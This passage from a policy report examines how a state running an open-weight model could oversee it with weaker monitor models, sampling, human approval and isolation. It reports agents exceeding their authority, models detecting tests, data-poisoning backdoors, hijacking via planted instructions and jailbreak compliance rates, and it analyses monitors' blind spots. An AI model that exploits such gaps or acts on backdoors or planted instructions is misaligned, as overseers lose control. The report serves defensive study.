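A state that waits for a better monitor may find that monitor harder to trust, because the case for trusting a monitor often rests on its being weak. A model that cannot follow a plan for more than a few steps is unlikely to pursue a hidden aim for long without making an obvious mistake. But the monitor also has to be capable enough to detect problems in the frontier model's work.

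Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a weaker model can be a useful monitor. A clerk who could not write the tax program can still see that a correction to the VAT rates should not change the list of user accounts, and a weak monitor might catch that too. The monitor would be much less likely to catch a wrong calculation that looks like normal code and affects only a few taxpayers.

A more recent open model would catch more, but an operator can hardly argue that it is too weak to cause harm, especially if it can read diplomatic cables. In a study that Epoch AI published in October 2026, one such model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

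Choosing a small model does not guarantee a weak one. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling 2 Mini scored 48.2 per cent on DeepSWE v1.1, while the April preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 60 times as many parameters, scored 12.8 per cent on DeepSWE. The two tests may differ in version and set-up, but a gap this large suggests a model that runs on a laptop can now code better than a very large model from the same year.

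A model like Gemma 4 31B looks like a sensible compromise for the tax office. It codes well and can follow a fairly long log, but it is too capable to be trusted on the basis of weakness alone, so the ministry would need other evidence that it is trustworthy. It is easier to argue that Gemma 3 27B is harmless, but judging by the scores above, it would miss much more.

### Smaller siblings of the main model

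If the ministry's main model is an open release, the developer may also offer a smaller version that seems a natural choice for the monitor. The engineers would already know much of the software. DeepSeek, for example, released V4 Pro and V4 Flash on the same day, under the same licence, and gives one description of the training data for both.

The shared origin is also the main reason for caution, because a fault from the training data or methods can appear in both models. If DeepSeek's training rewarded answers that merely looked correct, V4 Pro might write such answers and V4 Flash might approve them.

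A monitor can be even more closely related to the model it watches. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of a much larger model, and Engadget's *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* reports that Glimmer is based on the company's closed Spark 1.2. If a state obtained Spark and used Glimmer to watch it, the monitor would probably have learned to imitate the model it was checking. Meta said in August that it would soon release Spark's weights as well, so a state might not need to steal them.

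A state could choose a monitor from a different company than its main model, such as Gemma 4 to monitor DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the two models may still share influences. If Chinese companies have distilled American frontier models, as American agencies say, some models from rival companies have learned from the same source. A monitor released before the main model existed avoids part of this problem because it cannot have learned from the main model's outputs. Both may still have picked up the same faults from the same public text.

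## What it takes to justify trust in a weaker model

Suppose the ministry picks Gemma 4 31B to monitor DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the minister asks why anyone should trust Gemma. The engineers could give three different answers: that it is too weak to plan against its operator, that nobody has tampered with it, or that it does not serve the interests of a foreign developer.

None of these claims implies the others. A weak model can have a hidden flaw that makes it approve certain commands, because approving a command takes no planning. A copy that exactly matches the developer's release can still be biased towards the developer's government. An honest developer can release a model that is too capable to count as harmless.

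| Claim | Evidence it needs | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak to plan against its operator | Hard tests in which skilled people try to get the model's best performance | The developer, a government institute or an independent laboratory |
| Nobody has tampered with it | For the copy, a matching checksum; for the original, a full record of its training | The ministry can check the copy, but usually only the developer has the record |
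| It does not serve a foreign developer's interests | Tests on subjects where those interests conflict with the operator's, in the operator's languages | An assessor whom the operator trusts |

### Testing for weakness

A capability evaluation gives a model a large set of tasks with checkable results and counts how many it completes. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

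To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then estimated the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted all the results. On its published scale, every 200 points multiplies the odds of success by about three. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same task are more than 12 times as high. If GPT-5.5 succeeds at a task half the time, V4 Pro should succeed about 7 per cent of the time.

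A result of 7 per cent would be poor for a model used to do the task, but it may be far too high for a monitor that is supposed to be incapable of it. An operator who relies on a model's weakness needs to know the most it could do, and benchmarks mostly report averages.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, and reached step 17 on average. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35 per cent chance of failing ten times in a row, so the testers could have seen no success at all. To be 95 per cent confident that a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, they would need about 300 attempts, all of them failures.

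The testing set-up can also lower a model's score. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that CAISI tests coding with a command line and a fixed token budget, without the more elaborate tools that companies train their models to use. They add that three of the nine benchmarks account for most of V4 Pro's low score. CAISI ran only part of one of those three and estimated the rest.

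DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI puts it eight months behind. Developers have a commercial reason to make their models look strong, so an operator should use CAISI's lower estimate of the model's ability when judging whether it is competent enough to be a monitor, and DeepSeek's higher estimate when judging whether it is weak enough to trust. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so a low score may not reflect what they would do in real use.

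The ministry can lower the standard of proof for a monitor's weakness by restricting what the monitor can do. A monitor that only reads logs and returns a score, with no tools or network connection, would need to be much more capable than one that can run commands to carry out a plan of its own. It could still do harm by returning the wrong score.

### Checking the copy

The easiest evidence to get is that the model file's checksum matches the developer's. If even one weight had been changed, the checksums would differ. The engineers should get the developer's checksum from a separate source, because anyone who altered the file on a mirror site could also alter the checksum printed beside it. The check takes minutes and doesn't require an AI specialist.

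Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that the American delivery company DoorDash also checks its model files this way and allows only secure formats. Some older formats can contain programs that run when someone opens the file, while safer ones hold only data such as the weights.

Many of the four-bit models that fit on a small graphics card come from volunteers who compressed the developer's release. Compression changes the files, so their checksums don't match the developer's. If the ministry downloads one of these models, it has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer. It would do better to download the developer's files, check them and compress them itself, though this takes more disk space and some skill.

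A checksum also doesn't establish a model's provenance, the record of who trained it, on what data, and who changed it afterwards. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party points out that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. According to Uren, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, based a model of its own on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A buyer who chose Anysphere's model to avoid Chinese ones would still have been using a model derived from one.

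### Poisoned training data

An exact copy of a model may still be unsafe because the original may have been compromised during training. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the public web, and an outsider who plants text there may influence the model without access to the developer's computers. Researchers call this data poisoning. It can give the model a backdoor, which means that the model behaves normally until a particular phrase appears in its input.

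*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

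The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. To test whether it worked, the team had each model continue 300 test texts, with and without the phrase, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and gibberish scores high. The team counted a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, and the rise was above 200 by the end of training, but it did not work with 100. It worked on the largest models even though they were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for a 13-billion-parameter model.

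The team found the same pattern in smaller experiments with other backdoors. One made a model switch from English to German. Another, added during fine-tuning, made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The fine-tuned models still behaved normally when given a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, so an engineer who tried thousands of ordinary inputs would probably notice nothing. Souly and colleagues warn that typical evaluations can miss such backdoors.

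These experiments do not show that anyone has poisoned Gemma or another candidate monitor. They also used much less data than companies do now. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be trained on almost 60 times as much text as the largest model in the study, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough to poison it. Writing gibberish is also a simpler behaviour than approving one kind of sabotage.

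But a monitor is a particularly bad place for a backdoor, because an attacker may need only one wrong approval at the right moment. Only the developer can search the training data, unless it has published them, and a few hundred poisoned documents are hard to find among billions. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, though by varying amounts. The ministry could try this, but its own logs are a poor source of clean text, since the untrusted model wrote much of them.

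### Testing for foreign interests

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner argue that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it. They are concerned about Chinese models in America, but a ministry in Tehran could make the same argument about Gemma. Some of this influence can be measured, and CAISI has done the most public work on that.

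In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. It covered general ability, cost and three kinds of behaviour.

One set of tests covered hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in the material an agent is working on. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those built on American frontier models. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* adds that V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48 per cent of hijacking attempts in one test, while the leading American model produced none.

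In the misuse tests, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Both results describe poor security, which matters for a monitor because it reads text that someone else wrote. But any attacker could exploit these weaknesses, so they are not evidence that a model serves the Chinese government.

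The political tests are more relevant to that question. CAISI's testers asked 190 open questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and Chinese, and counted how often the answers repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many as the American ones, though the absolute rates were modest. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 repeated such claims in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models.

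A monitor that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan could still be good at spotting a wrong VAT rate. It would be a worse choice for checking summaries of cables about the South China Sea, because it might fail to flag a slanted summary.

Political training may also affect technical work. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an opinion article that favours restrictions on Chinese models, cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike about DeepSeek-R1. The model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request touched on a subject that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This could be an unintended side effect of training the model to avoid those subjects, but the code would be just as unsafe for a ministry whose country has a dispute with China.

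### The evaluator's own interests

CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which promotes American industry. When the DeepSeek results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) notes that the full report calls Chinese models "adversary AI".

Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls CAISI's report a political hit piece. He objects that some benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat them, and that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. He also points out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spyware, and that a model running on the user's machine sends nothing to China.

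Hartford has an interest too, since he makes models without safety restrictions. He is wrong to say that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open model, because the comparison included gpt-oss. Private benchmarks also have a legitimate purpose, since questions from a public test can end up in training data, and models may then score well from memory.

CAISI's later evaluations include results favorable to Chinese models, so they don't look like a campaign against them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks ever succeeded against the Chinese model, although it resisted newly developed attacks less well than closed American models did. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It chose the benchmarks for that evaluation before seeing the results.

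Hartford's point about American bias is harder to answer. CAISI has a mandate to look for foreign influence in the models of America's rivals, but not to find out whether an American model would favour the United States when it checks an Iranian or North Korean government's work. A state hostile to the United States therefore gets a good deal of information about Chinese models but almost none about whether Gemma has this bias, which is what it would most want to know.

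Involving a second government makes an assessment more credible only if the operator trusts that government. Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 together, and the United States shares testing methods with nine other governments. An article in Just Security argues that joint assessments would be harder to dismiss as American protectionism. They may persuade an undecided government in Africa or South-East Asia, but officials in Pyongyang would regard both Britain and the United States as adversaries.

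The Straits Times' *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reports that Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation in July 2026 as an alternative to American-led governance. It is unclear whether this body will test models at all, and it would have its own reasons to favour Chinese ones. A state that distrusts both Washington and Beijing appears to have no neutral assessor.

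A low-capacity state can still learn something from tests run by a model developer's rivals. An American institute has good reason to look for faults in a Chinese model, so a long search that finds nothing is mildly reassuring. But the institute may not have looked for the right faults, and a government that found a useful flaw in a rival's model might keep it secret. The House committees' report has a classified annex, so not everything that American officials know about these models is public.

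### Staff and budget

A state could try to produce the evidence itself. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, Britain's AISI is the best-funded agency of its kind, with an annual budget of about £66 million, while its American counterpart, CAISI, gets $10 million a year. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026. A Just Security contributor calls CAISI underfunded and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation that regularly evaluated Chinese models.

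Staff numbers are harder to find than budgets, but we can estimate them roughly. If half the money goes on staff and each person costs $200,000 a year including overheads, $10 million pays for 25 people and $60 million pays for 150. AISI's budget would pay for around 200.

The ministry needs much less than this because it has to judge only one monitor, not every new frontier model. A minimal team might have eight people: three who can build and run tests, two who know the government's networks, one who knows the tax system, one security specialist and one linguist. At $100,000 each, plus $200,000 for computing and equipment, the team would cost $1 million a year. North Korea could afford this many times over if the defector's figure for its cyber budget is even roughly right, while Haiti would find it harder.

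Running existing tests costs very little. One of CAISI's hacking benchmarks has 285 challenges, each with a budget of a million tokens by CAISI's weighted count. Even if a model used the full budget on every challenge, the whole benchmark would cost around $1,000 at DeepSeek's highest listed price for V4 Pro. Most of the expense is employing people who can write new tests, notice when a set-up is making a model perform below its ability, and recognise a suspicious result.

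Original research takes more people and more computing power. The poisoning study had 13 authors from five institutions. Under the same assumptions as for training a monitor from scratch, its 72 training runs would take about a month on the 256-accelerator cluster and two and a half years on the single server.

Eight people would also be more than the ministry's entire original technical staff. Specialists readily leave poor countries, so building such a team might take years, and until then the ministry's judgement of a model would deserve little confidence.

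### Borrowing trust from published evaluations

The ministry could avoid most of this cost by choosing a model that other people have already tested. If the checksum of its copy matches the developer's, the ministry has the same weights as everyone else using that release, and a well-run evaluation of those weights applies to its copy, whoever paid for the evaluation. Millions of other users may also have found the more obvious faults.

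CAISI works much as the ministry would. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented servers, some of them with H200s. It then repeated two of the developer's published tests to check its set-up. The ministry's engineers could do the same, and a score far below the published one would reveal the sort of wrong setting that corrupts a model's output without producing an error message.

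A downloaded model does not change, so other researchers' findings from this year will still describe it in five years, although attackers will have found new methods by then.

However, a state choosing a small monitor can use less of the published evaluation work than the number of publications suggests. Almost all the Chinese models that CAISI has assessed are far too large to fit beside DeepSeek V4 Pro on one server. Much of the published evidence on Gemma 4 31B, including the scores that make it look suitable, comes from Google, its developer. According to Just Security's contributor, AISI's publications covered only American systems until this year.

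Wide use is weaker evidence than it seems, because many users rely on someone else to have done the testing. Microsoft says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it hosts but does not sell directly, which include the open Chinese ones, and that it leaves risk evaluation to the customer. Whether test results are published can also depend on politics. The same contributor, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

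The published results apply less well to any version of the model that the ministry has changed. CAISI tested an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users. A four-bit copy might behave differently, and a fine-tuned one is in effect a new model. Even leaving out a special prompt that the developer supplies lowered GLM-5.2's scores on the mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent. The House committees note that someone can strip the safeguards from an open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 altered in this way.

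The tasks also differ. CAISI's tests measure whether a model can solve a problem, refuse a request or resist an attack. None of them has a small model read another model's work on a government network and decide whether an official asked for it. Diplomatic work is even further from the usual benchmarks. CSIS's *Hawkish AI* warns that general-purpose models make inconsistent and often escalatory choices in simulated foreign-policy crises, and recommends testing them on scenarios written by experts. A monitor with these tendencies might fail to flag a draft reply that would worsen a border dispute.

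Results also do not carry over reliably from one language to another. In late 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of political questions. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator who tested only in English would have missed most of the effect. We cannot tell from these four languages how the model would answer in Persian or Tigrinya.

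The ministry would have to fill these gaps with its own tests. The engineers could take 300 real requests in the local language, plant a fault in the agent's response to each, and see whether the monitor catches each fault. At 15 minutes per case, this would take one person about two weeks. If the monitor caught all 300, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 1 per cent of faults like these. They would learn nothing about faults they had not thought to plant, or about a backdoor whose trigger phrase appeared in none of the 300 requests.

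## What remains when the monitor, the spare computation or both are missing

The ministry's engineers might finish their tests and still not trust Gemma 4 31B, or they might trust it but lack the spare computing power to run it alongside DeepSeek V4 Pro. There are four possible cases: an operator can have both a trusted model and spare computing power, only the model, only the computing power, or neither.

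| Resources | Monitoring | Deferral | Resampling | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted model and spare computation | Every step, before it takes effect | Any doubtful step that the trusted model can do | Wherever it helps | Little, though each safeguard can still fail |
| Trusted model only | Part of the work, or all of it late or at a slower pace | A few sensitive steps | Hardly any | Some harmful steps may take effect before the monitor sees them |
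| Spare computation only | None by a trusted model | Only to a person | Yes, if a person or a simple program compares the versions | Independent judgement of the main model's work |
| Neither | None | Only to a person | None | All automated checking by a model |

The small cluster probably belongs in the third row, since it has 32 servers but no institute to vet a monitor. A busy single server without a vetted monitor belongs in the last row. The slow machine can fit a small monitor on its graphics card but needs hours to write a second version of anything, so its row depends on whether the engineers have evidence that the monitor can be trusted. Even the top row offers no guarantee, because well-resourced developers, including Anthropic, also had agents exceed their authority on real systems in 2026.

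### More answers from the same model

An operator with idle servers and no trusted model can generate three versions of every repair to the tax program and go with the majority. How much this helps depends on why the model makes mistakes. If it slips at random on a tenth of its attempts, at least two of the three versions will be wrong in only 2.8 per cent of cases:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

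If a model always gets the same tenth of repairs wrong because of something it learned in training, all three versions will be wrong in those cases. They may also agree with one another, which makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

A hidden aim is more like a fault that every version shares, because the same weights produce them all. If the model acted on the aim only sometimes, an odd version might still stand out. But the engineers do not know how often it would act on it, and drawing more samples cannot show that all of them are free of the fault.

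Asking a second copy of the model to review the work has the same weakness. Models are poor at correcting even their own unintentional mistakes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that, on average, models failed to correct 64.5 per cent of the errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors appeared in text from elsewhere.

That result suggests a remedy that needs few resources: start a new session and show the model its work as if somebody else had written it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) originally reported that this improved error detection. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) recalculated the results without a doubtful run and found that the gain was small and not statistically significant.

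The later experiment also tested reviews by other models. It used 30 pieces of work, including program code and tutorials, all apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6, with five errors planted in each. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions together found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one such review and one by a different model together found 56.7 per cent.

A ministry should be careful about what it concludes from this. The best reviewer, GPT-5.4, may simply have been better at reviewing, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the model that had written the work. The paper's only author, Song, could not verify some of the older records. None of the planted errors came from a model trying to deceive its reviewer.

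### A second model that nobody has vetted

The cluster could also run a model from another company, even with no evidence that the model is trustworthy. This would probably reveal more than running a second copy of the main model, because another company's model is less likely to share the main model's faults. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap most between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a basic design. A ministry that replaces a weak reviewing model with a stronger one may therefore get mistakes that are more like the main model's.

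*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this overlap on 568 forecasting questions, using GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The figure is usually 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A standard formula converts correlation into an equivalent number of independent opinions. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, averaging their answers is worth

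n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, whereas three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. The models in that study are now old, and forecasting differs from reviewing commands, so the numbers may not carry over to a monitor. They do suggest that an operator should not count three models as three separate witnesses.

### Ordinary mistakes

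Most of what goes wrong when an AI agent works in a tax office has nothing to do with hidden aims. The agent will misread a request, delete the wrong file or forget a special case in the VAT rules. A second copy of the agent, an unvetted model or a simple test program will catch some of these mistakes, so the ministry should use such checks even though they might miss something worse.

Published figures support this reply. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports Anthropic's own results for Auto Mode, a feature that automatically checks the actions of the company's coding agent. The check missed 17 per cent of actions that went beyond the agent's task and raised false alarms on 0.4 per cent of ordinary traffic. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would trigger about four false alarms, which one engineer could easily handle. Anthropic still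 advises against using Auto Mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, a description that fits a government network.

Several imperfect checks together can catch more bad actions than any one of them. *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) describes this layering as the strategy AI developers have adopted, since every current safeguard has flaws. If two checks each missed 17 per cent of bad actions for unrelated reasons, only about 3 per cent would get past both, but 17 per cent would still get through if both checks missed the same actions.

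People can also lose the benefit of the extra check by relying on it too much. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes this point about doctors who work with language models. A doctor and a model may fail on different cases, but this helps less once the doctor starts to defer to the model. An engineer might likewise read a repair less carefully after seeing that a second copy has approved it. The ministry can reasonably use self-review to reduce ordinary errors, but it should not give the agent wider permissions because of it.

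### Monitoring part of the work

An operator with a trusted model but too little computing power has to choose what the monitor reads, when it reads it, or how fast the main model works.

Reading a random sample takes the least computation. If the monitor reads one task in ten, its overhead beside DeepSeek V4 Pro falls from 16 per cent to 1.6 per cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. It should read whole tasks, because it often needs the earlier steps to judge a later one. Let q be the share of tasks that it reads, c its chance of recognising a harmful task and n the number of harmful tasks. If its successes are independent, the chance that it catches at least one is

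1 − (1 − qc)ⁿ

If the monitor samples a tenth of tasks and has an 80 per cent chance of recognising harm, it has an 8 per cent chance of catching a single harmful task, a 57 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten, and a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50. Sampling would therefore probably reveal a fault that keeps producing wrong tax bills, though perhaps only after dozens of them. It would probably miss a one-off error, such as the agent sending a secret cable to the wrong person.

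The engineers can improve the odds by always including tasks that touch access rights or live records and sampling the rest. They will then cover fewer of the tasks that look routine.

Reviewing every action afterwards cannot prevent harm, so it suits work that the ministry can undo. Casper and Mindermann describe proposals by Chinese and American organisations for "undo" functions that reverse a group of an agent's actions at once. The tax office could get much of this protection by keeping a copy of the previous day's database, as long as the agent cannot alter the copy or the log that the monitor reads.

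For work that is not urgent, the ministry can hold back the agent's results until the review is complete. The agent writes repairs during the day, the monitor reads them at night and an engineer installs the approved ones in the morning. The monitor still reviews all of the agent's work, and harmful repairs can still be stopped before they are installed, but each repair waits a day. The ministry can also swap models twice a day, because a drive that reads 2.4 GB per second can reload V4 Pro's weights in about six minutes.

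The remaining choice is to slow the main model down so that the monitor can check every step before it takes effect. On a full server, this reduces the main work by about a seventh with the small monitor, and by much more with a large one. That loss is acceptable for summarising cables, but in network management a queue of commands waiting to be checked could itself be dangerous.

### How much a person can read

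Without a monitor, the engineers could read the agent's work themselves. At 50 tokens per second, one stream of text comes to 180,000 tokens an hour, or about 135,000 words. At 238 words a minute, about the average for adults reading ordinary English prose, a person would read 14,280 words an hour, so keeping up with the stream would take more than nine readers.

The real number would be higher. Code and server logs take longer to read than prose, and nobody can read them carefully all day. If the model ran around the clock and each person read for six hours a day, the ministry would need 38 people for one stream. The estimate also leaves out what the model reads, which in the tax-office example is twice as much as it writes.

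One person can keep up with about five tokens per second. The slow machine generates three or four, so a single official could in principle follow all its output. The operator with the worst hardware may therefore have an oversight method that the other two can't use at full speed. An owner of a faster machine could slow it down to allow the same oversight, but would lose nine-tenths of its output.

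Approving only consequential actions changes the result much more. The tax-office agent writes 1,000 tokens per step, so at 50 tokens per second it takes 20 seconds to write each one. Leaving out reading and waiting, it would complete 1,440 steps in an eight-hour day. If an engineer spends five minutes on each approval, the work comes to:

| Steps that need approval | Approvals per day | Staff time per day |
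|---|---|---|
| All | 1,440 | 120 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 144 | 12 hours |
| 1 in 50 | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 14 | 1.2 hours |

One engineer could review one step in 50 and still have time for other work, but choosing which step to review is difficult. Casper and Mindermann cite Singapore government guidance that recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user specifies. A simple program can recognise a command that deletes records, but it is less able to recognise unusual behaviour, because that requires some knowledge of what is normal. For that, the ministry would need something like the monitor it lacks.

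Looking at actions one by one also hides connections between them. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. Suppose the agent adds a contractor to a mailing list in the morning and sends a summary of a cable to that list in the afternoon. An engineer who sees only the second request might approve it without knowing that the contractor will receive the summary. The approval screen should therefore show an action's effects, including the names of the recipients, though this takes extra programming.

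### How well people review

Even when people have few enough approval requests to consider each one, they let through much of what they should stop. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance.

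The people who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3 per cent of the seven. They took an average of 142 seconds to make all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Another group saw only the actions that an AI reviewer referred to them. The reviewer referred all seven, and the participants approved 46.1 per cent of them.

That second result matters for operators who do have a trusted monitor. The AI reviewer made no mistakes on those actions, but almost half went ahead because a person approved them. Some approvals were probably reasonable from the participant's point of view. For example, most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counted as going too far. The participants were also handling an imaginary person's affairs, and an official responsible for real tax records might take more care, at least at first.

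People tend to review requests less carefully as they see more of them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 of the 105, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

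Researchers have studied this problem since long before language models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects approval fatigue with automation bias, or undue trust in a machine, and with Bainbridge's 1983 observation that operators lose skill and awareness as a machine takes over more of their work. They are therefore least ready to step in when it fails. For example, an engineer who has not written tax software for two years will find it harder to spot errors in the agent's version.

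Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them regular practice in the underlying work. A large company can do this, but a ministry with five engineers has few people to rotate. The person who approves an action there may be the same one who asked for it and wants the job finished.

Asking for more approvals can therefore reduce safety. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the workload grows, and found that sending this reviewer every action was less safe than sending only some. The simulation involved no real people and its result follows largely from the assumption about fatigue, but it agrees with what practitioners report.

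Some evidence suggests that experienced users supervise agents differently rather than simply less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models. According to Casper and Mindermann's summary, it found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works only if somebody is watching and understands the task, which is hard to arrange for a government system that runs all night.

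### Disconnecting the machine

The cheapest substitute is to run the model on a machine with no network connection, which costs very little and requires no trusted model or spare computation. An engineer can check that the network cable is unplugged and the wireless hardware removed far more easily than they can check what a model will try to do. Disconnecting the machine also protects against faults that nobody thought to test for, because the model cannot reach a foreign server whatever causes it to try.

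Disconnecting the model from outside networks also suits a government with stolen weights, because it already has a reason to keep them inside the building. A person can carry documents in and answers out on a drive.

But people still act on those answers. If the agent writes a faulty repair and an engineer installs it, the fault still reaches the tax system. A slanted summary of a cable can mislead the minister just as easily when the model that wrote it is isolated. Isolation prevents the model from acting directly and gives people a natural point at which to check its work, but someone still has to check it.

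The larger problem is that much of what a state wants from a frontier model requires a connection. An isolated machine can do two of the minister's three jobs, writing code and summarising cables, with some delay. It cannot do the third, network management, nor can it run an agent that answers taxpayers online, follows communications as they arrive or carries out operations against foreign computers. A hacking agency like the one behind Kimsuky could use an isolated model to write programs or translate documents, but it would give up the speed that makes an agent attractive.

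A compromise is to connect the machine to the government's internal network but keep it off the internet. The agent could then manage part of the network without sending data abroad directly. However, this gives the least protection to the tax records and user accounts, where a failure would hurt the ministry most, because they are on the same internal network. The safeguard also depends on the internal network having no outside connection of its own, which a small team may find difficult to confirm in an old system.

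### Permissions, rules and fewer tasks

If the agent must have a connection, the ministry can limit what the agent may do over it. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its current task requires. Casper and Mindermann call this principle one of the clearest points of agreement on managing agents. These limits work when the operating system enforces them, so that the agent cannot change its own permissions. They require little computation but a good deal of engineers' time, since each new task may need different access.

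The principle conflicts with network management almost as much as isolation does. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, for instance, recommends that agents never have administrator privileges. A network administrator without them can view most settings but change few, so the agent could diagnose a fault and propose a fix, but a person would have to carry it out.

Fixed rules are a cruder tool. A small program outside the model can refuse any command on a list, at any hour. But the officials who write the list have to be willing to ban actions outright, and Yan's experiment suggests that people avoid this. One group of participants wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the assistant asked about. Overall, 60 per cent of excessive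 actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40 per cent when people had no rules and decided every case.

Rules also have to match the commands that the agent uses. In a separate test, Yan had a language model sort software tools into categories, and simulated a "never" rule for each category. The model's mistakes would have let through 14 per cent of the tools that the rules should have blocked. A short list of permitted commands, written by an engineer, is safer because it blocks anything its author did not foresee, although this will include some legitimate work.

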